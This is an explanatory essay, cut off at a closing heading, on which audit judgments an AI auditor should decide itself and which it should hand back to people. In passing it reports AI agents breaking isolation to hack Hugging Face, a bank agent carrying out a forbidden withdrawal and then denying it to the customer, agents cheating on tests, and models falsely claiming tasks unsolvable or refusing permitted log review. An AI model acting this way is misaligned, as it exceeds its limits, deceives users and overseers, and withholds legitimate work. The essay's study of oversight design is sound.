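# Which judgments an AI auditor should hand back to humans

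## What AI auditors do and what it means to hand a judgment back

An audit is an independent examination of an organisation, product or technical system. The auditor compares evidence with pre-existing criteria and gives a verdict that people who took no part in the examination rely on. AI systems now do some of this work, such as testing accounting entries, reading technical files and searching other AI systems' activity logs. An *AI auditor* is an AI system that gathers or weighs evidence in an audit and proposes or issues verdicts. The *auditee* is the organisation, product or AI system under review. (Journalists also use "AI auditor" for a person who audits AI companies.) Anyone who uses an AI auditor must decide which questions it may answer alone and which it must hand back to a person.

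### Financial audits, conformity assessments and safety reviews

In a financial audit, the criteria are accounting standards, and the evidence consists of ledgers, invoices, contracts and managers' answers. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair, and investors and lenders act on that opinion without seeing the ledgers. Nobody can check every entry by hand, so auditors have always drawn samples and judged the rest from them. Alkan, a business journalist, argues that AI is removing this constraint because it can go through the whole ledger.

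A conformity assessment checks a product or an organisation against a standard or a law. Many medical devices, for example, need one before their makers can sell them in the European Union. The maker submits a technical file to a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated for the task. If the decision is favourable, the maker can put the CE mark on the device, and hospitals and patients then rely on that mark.

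Safety reviews of AI systems have the same parts, though the criteria are far less settled. Reviewers examine test results, incident reports and logs, then report whether a system behaved dangerously or whether its safeguards are good enough. Governments, customers and the public depend on the answer. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit of a leading AI company involves. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors need access to people above all. Vague criteria are a particular problem when the auditor is an AI, because it is hard to show that its verdict was wrong when people have not agreed what counts as a fault.

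### How far AI is in use in late 2026

The large accounting firms have moved fastest. In April, EY (2026) announced a global roll-out of AI agents inside the software behind its 160,000 audits. These agents are systems that pursue a goal over many steps without an instruction for each one. The 160,000 figure is the number of audits that run on the software, not the number that AI carries out. According to Alkan, the agents help to assign tasks, raise review notes, send requests to clients and answer questions with references to sources. EY planned to add evidence-gathering agents later in 2026, and it expects agents to support the whole audit process by 2028.

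KPMG has tested AI agents on a full audit of one company. More than 100 agents worked through every phase while a conventional team audited the same business (Umesh, 2026, *KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company*). Staff set the agents' objectives and reviewed their work. KPMG did not use the agents' audit to sign off the accounts, and it plans up to 20 more trials on larger audits (Daily Pioneer, *KPMG runs first end-to-end AI audit of UK-listed firm*). Cath Burnet, who heads the firm's UK audit practice, said the agents' work lined up with the normal audit "in most cases" (Ingham, 2026, *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans*). This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the human team may have made mistakes too and the firm that judged the match had also built the agents. Burnet also cautioned that few companies keep data clean enough for AI on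 a large scale.

Notified bodies have given AI simpler work. At a conference panel in Lisbon in May, covered by Al-Faruque (2026) in *Euro Convergence*, Sebastian Fischer of TÜV SÜD, a German notified body, described its internal system, IDAS. It checks whether a technical file is complete, compares blocks of text for consistency and confirms that the file refers to the right standards. GMED, another notified body, is working on AI for similar checks and has deliberately taken longer over it. Notified bodies are under pressure to go further because they face a backlog of files and growing complexity in those files. Erik Vollebregt, the lawyer who chaired the panel, could imagine a future in which a notified body's AI signs off simple matters and escalates the rest to people.

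Safety reviewers have turned to AI because of the volume of material they have to examine. In summer 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents that were meant to work in isolation coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days on OpenAI's premises and published their findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Semafor reports that the material consisted of roughly 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long, and more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged between agents. Greenblatt has since criticized how much the investigation relied on AI agents and the ways those agents failed. AI is also used to read transcripts in routine testing. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US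 government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes AI tools the center built to find cases where a model had cheated on a test.

### The basic terms

An invented example helps define the terms. A company requires a second manager to approve every payment above £10,000. An AI auditor examines 1,000 such payments, 20 of which in fact lacked the approval. It decides 900 itself and hands the other 100 back to humans.

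| Term | Meaning | In the payments case |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment | One question within an audit that needs its own answer | Did a second manager approve payment 417? |
| Verdict | The answer that the AI or a person gives to a judgment | "Payment 417: approved" |
| Abstention | Declining to give a verdict, whether or not anyone else then gives one | The AI marks payment 418 "unclear", because the signature is illegible |
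| Deferral, or handing back | Abstention in which the judgment passes to a person who must decide it | Payment 418 goes to an auditor, who asks the manager and records a verdict |
| Coverage | The share of judgments that the AI decides itself | 900 of 1,000, or 90% |
| False alarm | A verdict that reports a fault where there is none | The AI reports 15 approved payments as unapproved |
| Missed fault | A verdict that reports no fault where there is one | The AI passes 3 unapproved payments |
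| Base rate | The share of all cases that contain a fault | 20 of 1,000, or 2% |

Abstention and deferral come apart easily in practice. *OptionWorld* (2026), a set of tests for AI personal assistants, had two language models review records of what the assistants did, and allowed them to mark any single judgment as uncertain. A mark like that is an abstention. It turns into a deferral only if some person then has to settle the point. (In this study human reviewers examined all 144 records of the main experiment, marked or not.)

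An AI auditor can have a "human in the loop" without handing any judgments back. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, defines the term broadly as someone who directs, authorises or reviews what the system does while it runs. An employee who sets an agent's goal in the morning and reviews a summary in the evening fits that definition, but may not have made any of the judgments in between.

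The base rate matters because faults are usually rare, so an auditor can be highly accurate without finding any. An AI that passed all 1,000 payments unread would be right 98% of the time. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle requests from bank customers, 287 of 3,120 episodes broke a conduct rule, a base rate of about 9%. A reviewer that called every episode clean would have been right 91% of the time. High accuracy on its own is therefore weak evidence that an AI auditor is fit to decide alone, and designers need to count false alarms and missed faults separately.

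### Three reasons for giving no verdict

An AI auditor sometimes gives no verdict because the evidence is missing or contradictory, or because the question is beyond its skill. In one such case in KPMG's trial, an agent failed to match regulations with the company's documents, and a human auditor stepped in. An agent that reports such a failure itself has handed the judgment back, but if it carries on regardless, someone has to notice the failure.

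In other cases the AI is not allowed to decide, however good its answer would be. Vollebregt pointed out at the Lisbon panel that the law on notified bodies is based on the qualification of people and does not provide for qualified AI models. A person therefore has to make the certification decision, and just being "in the loop" is not enough.

Refusal has a different cause. Developers train their models to decline requests that look like help with hacking or other harm, and the material an auditor reviews can look like such a request. The UK's AI Security Institute reviewed 6,390 attempts by AI agents at hacking exercises and found that one agent had refused the task in 10% of its attempts. Those agents were taking a test, but a model that reviews the logs of a real attack reads much the same content. When researchers asked a range of current models to investigate the logs of an agent swarm,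 one refused every request.

An agent can refuse a task without openly declining it. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) includes a tool that sorts agents' behaviour into grades of refusal. One grade, "indirect refusal", covers agents that avoid a task in this way, including those that give up and claim that the problem has no solution. An agent that makes this claim appears to be reporting that it cannot tell.

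For the purpose of designing an audit, deferral means handing a judgment to a person only because the evidence is too thin for the AI to decide or because the authority to decide belongs to someone else. A model refuses, by contrast, because of how a request looks to it, so it may refuse a question that is easy and that it has every right to answer.

Suppose a company has an AI auditor read 500 logs from its own software agents, looking for attempts to break into outside systems, and the auditor returns no verdict on three of them. The first log stops halfway because the recording failed. The second shows a clear break-in, and the open question is whether the company should notify its regulator. The third contains working attack code, and the auditor declined to analyse it. The team files all three as "uncertain" and brings in a more capable model, as people often do when results are uncertain.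 The new model still can't see the missing part of the first log. It may well give a confident answer about notifying the regulator, although nobody authorised it to make that decision. It may also refuse to analyse the third log, and the team will count that refusal as caution in its figures.

Each of the three logs needed a different response. Someone had to recover the rest of the broken recording. The question about the regulator needed to go to whoever is responsible for such notices. For the attack code, the team needed a model that permits security work, or an arrangement with the model's developer to allow it. Failing that, a person could read the log, as long as the team recorded the problem as a gap in its tool rather than a hard case. Mistaking a refusal for a hard case is probably the most dangerous confusion in a safety review, because the model is likely to refuse most often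 on the logs with the worst content.

### Deciding too much and handing back too much

Schindler (2026) argues in *The most useful question about AI in audit* that an audit stands up to challenge only if the right answers go to a person. Any rule for choosing those answers can send a person too many answers or too few.

An AI auditor may decide a case that it should have handed back to a human. *The Harness Is the Model* describes a bank's agents whose customers asked, among other things, to withdraw from a credit agreement after the permitted period had ended. In the typical bad case, the agent broke the rule by carrying out the withdrawal, then told the customer that the period had expired and that it could not do so. Two AI judges, which saw the agents' actions as well as their messages, agreed that the agent had denied its own action in 26% of the 287 episodes with a violation. The true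 share is somewhat uncertain, because a scripted follow-up message from the customer may have invited the denial and the labels came from AI models. Whatever the exact share, an AI auditor that saw only the conversation would read a polite, correct refusal and have no reason to hesitate before passing the episode. Telling it to hand back difficult cases would not help, because this case would look easy.

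The opposite failure is to hand back so much that nobody reviews it carefully. The Hugging Face investigation had three investigators, who worked for six days, and 70,000 messages and files. If they had read for eight hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds for each item and no time for transcripts. People in that position skim and lean on whatever the machine has suggested, a tendency known as automation bias. The FRC's guidance lists it among the reasons a human decision at a checkpoint can go wrong. The record still looks better, because it shows a person's approval for every item.

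An arrangement can suffer from both failures at once, and lowering coverage so that the AI decides less may not reduce the number of faults that slip through. In the payments case, the 100 payments that went back to a person might all have been harmless ones with untidy signatures, while the 3 unapproved payments that the AI passed had neat, forged signatures. Lowering coverage to 80% would then have sent back another 100 harmless payments with untidy signatures, and the AI would still have passed the 3 forgeries.

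## Dividing an audit into judgments and choosing how each is decided

An AI auditor can be fit to settle one judgment in an audit and unfit to settle another. To assess the control at the company that requires a second manager to approve every payment above £10,000, an auditor has to answer at least four questions. The first is which payments were above £10,000, and a spreadsheet filter can list them. The second is whether each one carries a second signature, which an AI can check by reading the forms. The third is whether the signatures are genuine, which the forms may not show, as with the three forgeries that the AI passed. The fourth is whether three unapproved payments amount to a weakness that the company's owners should hear about. That depends on what matters to the owners, and somebody has to be accountable for the judgment.

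Asking whether the AI can be trusted with this audit means answering all four questions the same way. If the answer is yes, the AI decides even the last two, and if it is no, people have to read a thousand forms that a machine could have read.

The idea of automating work piece by piece predates AI auditors. In supervisory-control theory, which *Software Delegation Contracts* (2026) applies to AI programmers, designers choose a level of automation separately for gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Accreditation bodies, which supervise the organisations that certify products, now take a similar view of AI. *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment* (2026), issued jointly by the UK and German accreditation bodies, UKAS and DAkkS, requires certifiers to document where in their process they use AI and how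 far they rely on it, from administrative support to any attempt to delegate decisions.

### Five questions for each judgment

*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) turns the idea into a procedure for engineering projects in which a mistake could endanger people. In those projects AI produces designs, calculations and reports, whereas in an audit it produces a verdict or a document that a verdict depends on. Tan considers the procedure's structure transferable in principle, but has tried it on only one engineering project.

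The first step is to divide the audit into pieces that can each be decided in a single way. A requirement that reads as one question often contains several. For example, the EU's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. One checklist question in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) covers whether a company prepared this documentation before it sold the system, whether the documentation is clear and comprehensive, and whether it includes every element the law lists. The first part can be checked against a dated record and the last against the law's list, but only a reader can judge whether the documentation is clear.

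Each judgment then goes through five questions in order, until one of them settles how to decide it:

1. Does an established tool without AI already produce the answer, and would AI add nothing worthwhile? If so, keep the tool.
2. Can AI contribute something useful, and do the rules permit it? If not, use no AI.
3. May the AI's own answer become the verdict once it has passed a check or a person has accepted it? If not, a person decides, with the AI as adviser.
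4. Is there an approved version of the requirement that a computer can check, and a reliable program that checks it? If so, an answer that passes the check stands.
5. If there is an approved version but no such program, is there a statistical gate, meaning a rule tuned on cases with known answers that admits only some of the AI's answers? If so, an answer that the gate admits stands.

In every remaining case the AI drafts an answer, and a person accepts, revises or rejects it.

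The last two questions are about checks that exist today. If someone could write the program but has not, a person makes the judgment and the designer records the program as a goal. Tan applied this rule to the records of an aircraft-wing analysis from April 2026, which yielded 22 items. None qualified for a deterministic check or a statistical gate. Checks that the records had presented as formal or statistical verification were human judgments that nobody had recorded as such. All 22 also lacked some of the evidence their arrangement required, so Tan classed none as ready for use.

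None of the five questions deals directly with how much harm a wrong verdict would do, so someone has to weigh that at the third question, when deciding whether the AI's answer may stand. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists how serious a failure would be and whether its effects can be undone among the traits to consider before delegating a task. An audit team can correct a note in its working papers before it reports, but it is much harder to recall a certified product that has reached hospitals.

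### What each arrangement guarantees

Tan does not rank the arrangements from weak to strong, because they guarantee different kinds of things.

A deterministic check gives the same result every time it runs on the same input. Suppose an AI auditor has to search a 900-page file for the passage that deals with each item on a list. The search is laborious, but a simple program can confirm that every item has a passage and that the quoted words appear on the stated page. As long as the program works, every answer it accepts has those two properties, however unreliable the AI is. Some programs can be mathematically proven to work, but the evidence is more often testing and review. The program may also reject good answers, so the designer needs a fallback, such as having the AI try again or passing the item to a person. The program guarantees only what it checks, so a quotation that passes may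 still be useless.

A statistical gate suits requirements that experts can evaluate on a sample but not on every case. Experts mark a sample of the AI's answers as right or wrong, and the designer uses those marks to decide which new answers the gate admits. At a stated level of confidence, the gate guarantees a maximum error rate among admitted answers and a minimum share of cases admitted. This guarantee does not show that any particular answer is right. It applies to one declared population of cases and one version of the AI, so a material change in either requires recalibration. Agreement from a second model cannot replace the experts' marks, because models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues (2025), whom Tan cites, found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models.

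Human judgment comes in two forms. When the AI is an adviser, a person makes the decision and the AI's contribution is labelled as advice. When the AI is a drafter, its text becomes the verdict if a person accepts it. Both forms need a named person with the authority to decide, a record of the decision and its reasons, and a record of what the AI contributed. These requirements ensure that no verdict goes out without that person's decision, but the decision may still be wrong, and may be no better than the one the same person would have reached without AI. A signature therefore shows an investor or a hospital who is answerable for a verdict, but they need other evidence to know how often such verdicts are right.

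An established tool can decide a judgment if people have validated it and stated the conditions under which it works. The guarantee is that no AI output replaces the tool's answer. Whether the tool was right for the question is a separate judgment, because a script can calculate a product's accuracy correctly even when accuracy is the wrong thing to measure.

The arrangement with no AI guarantees only that no AI output went into the verdict, so the work can still be poor. Showing that no AI was used requires a record, because an assessor may have used a chatbot without mentioning it.

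All these guarantees assume that the inputs are sound. If a company has deleted the failures from its test log, a script that recalculates the accuracy will do the arithmetic correctly but still report a false figure.

### Why a one-off decision has no error rate

An error rate is calculated over many similar cases, and some audit judgments have no such group of cases. Suppose an auditor must decide whether a company can pay its debts over the next year, and the answer depends on a loan the company is renegotiating with one bank. Perhaps 2% of companies of its size fail within a year, and 30% of companies that have broken the terms of a loan. Even if both figures are accurate, neither measures how often the AI is wrong about cases like this one. To measure that, the designer would need the AI's verdicts and the true outcomes for many earlier cases of the same kind, and nobody can say which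 cases those are.

Tan bars one-off decisions from the statistical gate, even if the AI reports that it is 95% confident, and does not use subjective probabilities instead. The gate is meant to limit how often errors get through. Some statisticians would object that a probability can express a degree of belief about a single event, which is true, but such a belief does not provide that limit. One-off decisions can still use the other arrangements, since none of them relies on a population of cases.

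An audit that happens once can still contain judgments that recur. The AI answers the same question about a second signature for each of the 1,000 payments, so a designer can measure how often it is wrong. The decision whether to tell the owners about the three unapproved payments comes up only once. The investigation of the Hugging Face hack also included both kinds of judgment. Sorting 70,000 messages and files by type was a recurring task with a measurable error rate, while explaining why the agents acted as they did was a one-time judgment.

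### When an answer passes the check and fails the requirement

Laws and standards state most requirements in ordinary language, but a program needs exact conditions, so somebody has to translate the requirements into those conditions. Tan treats approving that translation as an act of authority, which does not prove that the translation is faithful. A check can therefore apply the conditions correctly and still admit something the requirement was meant to keep out.

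Software developers, for example, often judge a code change by running automated tests, but they need a change they would be willing to add to their project. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI, most of which had passed the tests. After adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions, METR estimated that they would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. Some changes did not fix the problem, some broke other code and some were badly written. The AI systems dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to revise their work, so the share rejected may well be lower today.

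The requirement in this study was itself uncertain. When the maintainers reviewed human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, they approved only 68%. Competent people may disagree about whether something meets a requirement, and then no program's verdict can match all of theirs.

A check can also be too strict. In an audit, this wastes time on false alarms, whereas a check that is too loose misses faults. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that at least 59.4% of the problems audited from the same collection had tests that rejected correct solutions. METR found this fault in only one of the 27 problems it examined for it, but OpenAI had deliberately picked problems that models often failed, where such faults were likely.

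The translation is especially hard for law. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) summarises a survey by Kosenkov and colleagues of research on how software comes to comply with regulations. Of the 255 studies that reported a challenge, 96 cited the abstractness of the regulations. Official standards could supply some of the missing detail for the AI Act, since the law presumes that a system built to them complies. But only one such standard had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), and it covers companies' quality management. For most other requirements, an organisation that wants a program to do the checking has to write its own translation.

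A person, not an AI, should approve the translation of requirements into checks. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project in which AI agents wrote computer-checked proofs, three of the statements the agents were trying to prove were false. All three had survived several rounds of the AI's own review, and the agents kept rewriting their proofs until a person found the fault by constructing counterexamples. *AI4SLT* recommends that a person review every statement before anyone tries to prove it. An audit team can likewise have someone compare each check with the original requirement before the AI auditor starts work.

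### The wing-spar study

Tan tested the framework on the structural analysis of a 2.4-metre aluminium segment of a wing spar, a beam that runs along the inside of an aircraft wing. Tan divided the analysis into 17 units of work and fixed the criteria, tolerances and tools in advance. A deterministic check decided one unit, established tools handled six, and a person decided the other ten. AI drafted work for four of those ten and advised on the other six. Tan used no statistical gate, because a single analysis has no population of recurring cases.

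For the unit with the deterministic check, the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program that builds the segment's shape in design software. The model could not see the check's code or the reference design. The check ran the program and made 23 measurements and validity tests, including the number of faces, the positions of holes and the areas of surfaces. Positions had to be accurate to within a thousandth of a millimetre. The shape passed all 23 on the first attempt. Tan had earlier tried the check on 15 deliberately spoiled shapes, including one with a hole one millimetre out of place, and it had rejected them all. One success is almost no evidence of how often the model would succeed, as Tan points out, so assurance that a shape is correct has to come from the check.

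Established software then calculated the stresses in the metal. It divides the shape into thousands of small triangles, and engineers repeat the calculation with smaller triangles to see whether the answer settles. To pass under Tan's rule, the calculated stress had to stay below the metal's yield strength, the point at which it starts to deform permanently, and change by no more than 5% between the last two rounds. The highest stress that counted in the flange, the flat strip along the edge of the beam, was 246.5 megapascals, little more than half of the permitted 469. But the previous round had given 182.6, a difference of 26%, and the true figure might have been higher still.

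So none of the four stress criteria passed, and all four went to an engineer, who in this study was Tan. The two buckling criteria passed because their results had settled and were well clear of their threshold. Tan recorded the stress question as unresolved and changed neither the design nor the criteria.

The cause was a gap between the requirement and the rule Tan wrote to check it. Tan had expected an unreliable stress peak where the beam is clamped, so the rule left out that end. The highest remaining stress was at the other end, where the load is applied, which the rule did not allow for. When Tan later looked at the middle of the flange alone, the stress there had changed by only about 0.2%, which suggests that the trouble was confined to the ends. Tan did not use this finding to change the verdict.

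An AI auditor that only had to compare 246.5 with 469 would have confidently passed the flange. The judgment reached a person because the rule also required evidence that the figure was stable. Audit designers can likewise state in advance what evidence a favourable verdict needs, so that a judgment without it goes back to a person even when the AI is confident.

The study shows that someone can carry out the whole procedure, but it is weak evidence that the procedure improves decisions. Tan devised the framework, approved the criteria, reviewed the check's code and made all the human judgments, so nobody independent examined any of them. The study covers one workflow, run once. It does not compare the framework with ordinary engineering practice, so it cannot show whether the framework catches more mistakes or saves time.

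### A technical file in eight judgments

The same procedure can divide up the technical file for a high-risk AI product. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027 for listed areas of use and in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The European Commission's *Annex IV*, as worded before the May 2026 amendments, lists what the file must contain, including signed test reports, an explanation of why the performance measures are appropriate, and a description of how the company manages risk. Under the Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the file, may demand further evidence, and runs its own tests if the company's do not satisfy it. It then issues a certificate or refuses one and gives detailed reasons.

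Suppose a company submits the file for software that identifies people in camera footage, and the notified body wants to use an AI auditor. The notified body might divide the work as follows.

| Judgment | How the notified body decides it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the file cover every item that Annex IV requires? | Deterministic check: the AI finds a passage for each item, and a program confirms the quotation and the page | Finding the passages is slow, but confirming them is easy |
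| Is the reported accuracy of 97% correct? | Established tool: a script recalculates it from the test log | AI adds nothing to the arithmetic |
| Do the figures in the AI's summary of the test reports match the originals? | Deterministic check: a program compares each figure with its source | A program can compare numbers exactly |
| Does the summary leave out anything important? | The AI drafts, and an assessor accepts, revises or rejects | Nobody has approved a definition of "important" that a program could check |
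| Is overall accuracy the right measure for this product? | An assessor decides, with the AI as adviser | Experts can disagree, and the notified body does not let an AI's draft stand as its opinion |
| Are the risk controls adequate? | An assessor decides, and the AI lists possible gaps as advice | The answer depends on how much remaining risk is acceptable |
| Can an operator stop the software in time? | No AI: an assessor watches a trial | The notified body wants a person's first-hand observation |
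| Should the product receive the certificate? | An authorised person decides, with the AI's material labelled as advice | The law provides for qualified people to take this decision |

The completeness check confirms only that a passage exists for each item and is on the stated page. A file whose whole section on risk reads "We take all risks seriously" would pass. Yet *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* explains that the documentation has to demonstrate the system's compliance with the law. The notified body depends on the assessor of the risk controls to catch such an empty section. A person also has to decide beforehand which items the program should look for, since Annex IV requires information only "as applicable" to the system.

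If the notified body handles many similar files, it could eventually use a statistical gate to accept some summaries without a person reading them. It would first approve a list of what every summary must contain and have experts mark a large sample of the AI's summaries against that list. A body that sees only a few such files a year would probably never collect a large enough sample.

Choosing a good arrangement for each of the eight judgments does not guarantee a reliable certificate. If each verdict had a 95% chance of being right and the errors were independent, all eight would be right only 66% of the time. In practice the errors are linked, because the assessor who judges the risk controls may rely on the AI's summary of the tests. Tan makes no claim about the reliability of a whole workflow and leaves open how errors pass from one unit to the next.

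### When the division itself is wrong

The people who draw up a table like this one can leave things out. In the example, nobody is assigned to check whether the people in the test footage resemble the people the software will have to identify. The company could test its product on well-lit footage of its own staff, correctly report 97% and receive its certificate, and the software could then fail in a dark railway station. An assessor might notice the problem while judging the risk controls, but only by looking beyond the assigned questions. Tan warns of this danger and calls it "review narrowing". When reviewers look only at what the computer leaves to them, nobody checks the parts of a requirement that were assigned to neither the computer nor the reviewers.

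This leads to the objection that the framework replaces one doubtful judgment, whether to trust the AI, with dozens of others. Someone has to judge whether AI adds value, whether its answer can be accepted, whether a checkable version is faithful, and whether the pieces cover the whole requirement. Tan concedes this and adds that two people may divide the same work differently and end up with different arrangements.

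Tan replies that the designer should treat these judgments like the rest of the work, recording each one with its justification and version and reviewing it when the requirement, the model or the check changes. Writing a checkable version of a requirement is also a unit of work that goes through the five questions, and if the requirement is in ordinary language, a person must give final approval. Software that sorted the judgments automatically would have to go through the five questions too.

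The reply is reasonable but incomplete. Anyone who trusts an AI with a whole audit has made the same choices without noticing, and a later reviewer cannot find a missing question if nobody wrote the questions down. But writing them down does not reveal what is missing, and in the wing-spar study the same person wrote and approved the records. Tan lists a second case, divided up independently, as future work. Without waiting for it, two assessors at a notified body can divide the same requirement separately and compare their tables. They should resolve any question that appears in only one table before the AI auditor opens the file.

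## Judgments reserved to people however accurate the AI is

Some judgments stay with a person however well the AI auditor performs in tests. A designer should identify these *reserved judgments* before testing begins. Tan's procedure covers them in its third question, whether the AI's own answer may become the verdict. There are five grounds for answering no, and some will remain valid longer than others as AI improves.

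### A law or standard requires an accountable person

Under current accreditation frameworks, certifiers must not delegate final decisions on conformity to an AI, according to a bulletin from UKAS and DAkkS. The same applies to the review of the evidence before the decision. An AI that has examined the technical file for a medical pump and found nothing wrong still may not issue the certificate. Where a standard gives the decision to a competent person, the two bodies treat that as a strict boundary, however good the AI is. Certifiers may use AI in the work leading up to the decision, but they have to consider how that work will be used. For example, translating an internal email is administration, but translating a technical document that assessors will rely on is part of the assessment.

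The bulletin adds no requirements of its own, so its force comes from existing standards. ISO/IEC 17065, which governs product certification, requires at least one person to make the certification decision and bars anyone who took part in the evaluation from making it, according to the clauses reproduced in European Accreditation's *Question 42.3 Participation of clients in the committees in charge of decision* (2021). Whoever reviews the results must also have taken no part in the evaluation, though one person may both review and decide. An assessor who spent a week correcting the AI's reading of the pump file therefore cannot sign the certificate. Except for committee members, those who decide must also be employees or contractors of the certifier or of an organisation it controls (European Accreditation's *Question 50.7 Committee members / CAB's personnel*).

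ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers the certification of management systems such as a company's procedures for information security, has similar rules. The people who decide whether to certify must be different from those who carried out the audit. European Accreditation accepts outsiders in the group that decides if they are competent, legally bound to the certifier and under its control. None of these clauses mentions AI, but they exclude it by requiring a person whom the certifier can employ or bind by contract.

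Newer standards are making room for automated checking while keeping people responsible for the result. The third edition of ISO/IEC 17024, a standard for bodies that certify people's skills, appeared in March 2026 (ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026)). The final draft of that edition, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), allows AI in any part of the certification process, provided that experts validate the results and people oversee the system. The certification body must still keep its authority over certification decisions and may not delegate them. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Conformity Assessment* (Anastasopoulos, 2026) describes a draft of another standard, ISO/IEC 17067, that anticipates assessment activities carried out entirely by automated tools. The draft treats whoever designs, deploys or operates such a tool as indirectly performing the assessment.

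Financial auditors work under a looser rule. ISA 220, the international standard on managing audit quality, makes one individual, the engagement partner, responsible for the audit and its report. The partner does not have to make every judgment, but must be involved enough throughout the audit to determine whether the team's significant judgments and conclusions are appropriate. An AI can therefore test a thousand payments, but a partner who has seen only its one-page summary would struggle to meet the standard.

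Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, protects individuals, so it does not apply to a verdict on a company's accounts. It does apply when an audit leads an employer to dismiss someone for expense fraud. People have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, specific laws and explicit consent. In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered a German agency that calculated credit scores for lenders. It held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. An employer that dismisses nearly everyone whom its AI marks as a fraud risk could face the same argument, even though a manager signs each letter. (The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so designers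 should check the text in force.)

The 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act, in force since 27 July according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026), do not change Article 14, on human oversight of high-risk systems, or Article 31, on the qualifications and independence of notified bodies (Council of the EU, 2026). Under a new provision, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where certain requirements, possibly including human oversight, may be limited for AI inside regulated products because the law on those products already gives equal protection. Any limit on human oversight would apply to how people supervise the product in use, and would not allow a notified body to let an AI certify it.

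Accountability alone does not require a person to decide each case. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about a discounted fare. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a tribunal rejected the argument, and the company had to answer for the statement although no employee had made it. A certifier could answer for its AI's certificates in the same way.

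The designer has to follow the rule even if that criticism is right. The rule also has some merit, because a named person can refuse to sign, can explain the decision to a court and may lose the right to practise. A company is usually held liable only after the damage is done. But naming a person helps only if the signatory has the evidence, the time and the power to refuse, and Li and colleagues warn that people without them may simply take the blame.

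### The question is how much risk or error to accept

An audit team finds that a company with a £10 million profit recorded £300,000 of sales a few days early. An error is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts, and the team has set its materiality level at 5% of profit, or £500,000. This error is below that level, but without it the company would have missed the profit target in its bank loan. An AI can find the early sales, add them up and predict how the bank would react. A person then has to decide how much error the lenders and investors should have to accept.

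In product safety, residual risk is the risk that remains after the maker has taken its precautions. An AI may estimate that a pump's alarm will fail once in 100,000 hours, and its estimate may well be more accurate than an engineer's. But even an accurate estimate does not settle whether that rate is tolerable.

An AI might represent the people at risk better than a partner whose firm the company pays, because it could learn what thousands of investors or patients are willing to accept. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) attempts something like this for humanitarian aid, with a small model intended to learn how people from different cultures would share out scarce help. But nobody has the correct answers for real preferences, so Nowak calls any output of such a model a hypothesis. To test the model, Nowak invented a population with known preferences and checked whether the model could recover them.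 It passed all 16 checks, though Nowak considers two of them weaker than their titles suggest, and it has not yet learned from real data.

Even if the AI always described people's preferences correctly, somebody would still have to decide whose preferences count, and whether a majority's tolerance for risk justifies imposing that risk on a particular patient. These questions have no record of right answers, so the AI could not be shown to answer them more accurately than a person.

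An AI can apply some limits without a person, though. Once a partner has set the level at £500,000 and added an exception for errors that hide a breach of a loan agreement, an AI can apply both to every entry in the ledger. With that exception, it would have reported the early sales.

### Competent experts legitimately disagree

Two qualified valuers assess the same warehouse. One values it at £8 million based on the rent it earns, and the other at £12 million based on what a developer would pay for the land. Both methods are respectable, but the company's accounts need one figure.

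Handing this judgment to a person may seem to achieve little, because the answer then depends on which expert is on duty, whereas an AI would at least treat similar warehouses alike. Much disagreement between experts is also just inconsistency, which METR had to adjust for in its study of software maintainers.

An audit team can find out which kind of disagreement it has by giving several experts the same cases twice, some weeks apart. If experts contradict their own earlier answers, their disagreement is partly noise and is a poor reason to reserve the judgment. An accurate AI might well improve on them. If each expert gives the same answer again, for reasons the others respect, the disagreement is about method or values. Averaging would then produce £10 million, a figure neither valuer would sign. Nowak similarly worries that fitting one model to the judgments of many cultures "could return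 a rule none of them holds".

For a disagreement of this second kind, a person should choose the method and record why, so that readers who prefer the other method can adjust the figure. The AI can help by reporting that experts are split instead of giving one confident number. It could also draft the explanation, and perhaps choose the method as sensibly as the person would, so disagreement alone is a weak reason to reserve the choice to a person. The reason is much stronger when the experts differ over how cautious the accounts should be, because they are then partly disagreeing about how much error is acceptable.

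### The judgment sets or reinterprets the criteria

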